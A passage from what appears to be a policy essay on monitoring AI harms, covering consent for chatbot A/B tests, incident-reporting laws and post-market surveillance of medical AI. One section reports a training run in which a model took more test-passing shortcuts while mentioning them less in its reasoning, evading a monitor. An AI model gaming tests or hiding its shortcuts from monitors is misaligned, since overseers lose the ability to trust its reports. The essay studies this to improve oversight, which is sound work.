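where m is the number of cases per hospital and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more than cases from different hospitals) to 1 (identical). With 1,000 discharge summaries per hospital, even a ρ of 0.001 doubles the number needed.

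### What AI users would have to agree to

NYU Langone did not ask patients for consent or let them opt out. Its ethics board classed the tests as quality improvement because the risk was minimal, the people running them were involved in patients' care, and the hospital promptly adopted whatever worked. The hospital tested only ways to get more people the care that doctors already recommended. Horwitz and colleagues say that testing whether a treatment is safe or effective requires a proper clinical trial.

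AI companies already compare versions on randomly chosen users, as OpenAI did before the flattering update. Users can react badly when they learn of such tests. For one week in 2012, Facebook changed how many emotional posts appeared in the feeds of 689,003 people to see whether this affected what they wrote. It relied on its terms of service for consent, and the results caused a public outcry when they were published in 2014.

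NYU Langone's limits suggest a reasonable rule for chatbots. A provider could compare two wordings of a crisis message without asking each user for consent if experts consider both acceptable, the provider tells users that it runs such tests, and it publishes the results. It should not keep people on a version that it suspects of worsening delusions just to measure the harm. Consent would not justify doing so, since the users most at risk may be the least able to judge the risk.

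A provider can usually give a repair to everyone at once, but it may have good reason to release an untested one gradually. It could then choose at random who gets the repair first and compare them with the other users for a few days. If the harm is severe and the unrepaired version is clearly worse, the provider should end the comparison and restore a safer version for everyone.

### Why training on the flags can hide the harm

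Once a detector flags replies that encourage delusions, a provider may want to train the model to produce fewer flagged replies. Training strengthens any behaviour that reduces the number of flags. That number falls whether the model stops encouraging delusions or encourages them in words that the detector misses.

Google saw a related effect by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without properly doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

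| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that counted those words would have shown a large improvement while the problem got worse. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were about 46 silent shortcuts at the end for every 11 at the start. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the silence, although the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model.

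The comparison with chatbots is limited because a reply that encourages a delusion is itself harmful, so training a model to avoid such replies can reduce harm. Written reasoning is only evidence of what a model is doing, and removing the words doesn't remove the shortcut. Training against a flag is most dangerous when the flag marks a symptom of the problem, such as certain words in the reasoning or a user's complaint.

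Even for harmful replies, the provider needs another way to check. Reading a random sample would hardly help with a harm that affects 5 in 100,000 conversations, because experts would have to read about 20,000 conversations to find each case. The provider could instead keep a second detector, built differently and never used in training, and have experts read what it flags. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend that automated graders preferably come from a different model family than the model they grade. User reports and hospital records are better still, because training can't directly teach the model to change them.

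### Who has to report what

Current laws mostly require companies to report serious incidents. The main deadlines are:

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to health | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread incidents or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
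| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
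| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Similar incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| US device rules | Manufacturers and hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries; for manufacturers, also dangerous malfunctions | The FDA; hospitals report injuries to the manufacturer | Manufacturers 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed; hospitals 10 working days |
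| British device rules | Manufacturers | Serious incidents | The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat |

Several of these duties have not started. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so Article 73 will in practice apply to most of them from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. For those devices, Article 73 adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries. Article 55 has applied since August 2025.

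Article 72 of the AI Act will follow the same delayed timetable. It goes further than incident reporting and will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a product's life. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes that for medical AI these data should include errors in different groups of patients, how often doctors override the software, and whether staff use it as intended. It also recommends that contracts specify which checks the provider and the hospital are each responsible for.

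The American state laws target catastrophes. SB 53 covers injuries caused by stolen models or loss of control, and risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer. It would probably not cover either a user's suicide after months of conversation or a 50% rise in wrong doses. The European rules on general-purpose models could cover the suicide if the model contributed to it.

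OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses severe risks under the Californian and European laws. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, automated monitoring, employees or users can trigger OpenAI's incident process. A team then looks for the cause, assesses the scope and contains the problem.

Experience with medical devices suggests that a duty to report is not enough. Price cites research that found 98% of the reports about AI in the FDA's database of device incidents concerned five devices, and most described the problem only as a "malfunction". Across all devices, almost a third of reports arrived late, most of those by more than six months.

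Regulators are considering broader monitoring of medical AI. In September 2025, the FDA asked for advice on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift and learn from clinical outcomes. The MHRA set up a national commission the same month to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

### Who should run the learning

Price thinks that a system built only to catch faults would miss much of what it could learn. It would record that a model reads scans badly for one group of patients, but might not record that the model does unusually well for another, or that one hospital gets better results by changing who receives its alerts. Price argues that hospitals should report successes too, since they will need much of the same infrastructure to report faults. Medicare could fund this by paying hospitals for using AI only if they report the information.

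Price expects companies to invest only slightly less in improvements if competitors can copy them, because hospitals mostly improve their tools to treat patients better, and changing a workflow costs little compared with developing a drug.

The argument is weaker for consumer chatbots. Hospitals and patients broadly agree on what counts as an improvement, but a chatbot company may count longer conversations or more thumbs-up ratings. A law that let companies use safety data for "improvement" would therefore need to define the term by benefits to users, such as fewer errors or fewer bad replies to people in crisis.

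Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* proposes a voluntary registry for medical AI, in which hospitals, manufacturers and suppliers of record software would share totals without patients' names. The FDA would set the goals and leave the daily work to the participants, since it has acknowledged that it lacks the resources to expand this kind of monitoring much. Paragon expects manufacturers to join because they fear being sued over faulty products, but the same fear could make them reluctant to collect evidence that plaintiffs might use against them.

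Suppliers have also been wrong about their own products. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model for predicting sepsis. In 2021, outside researchers found that the model performed substantially worse than Epic had reported. Under the Paragon Health Institute's proposal, a company like Epic could help run the registry that monitors its own software.

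Providers should still make the repairs, because they know the model and can change it within hours. An independent body should decide what counts as harm, receive the results on a fixed schedule and check whether each repair worked. The check should use at least one measure that the provider has not trained the model to satisfy. The provider wouldn't need permission for an urgent repair, but it would have to keep the old version and its records long enough for the body to compare the old and new versions.
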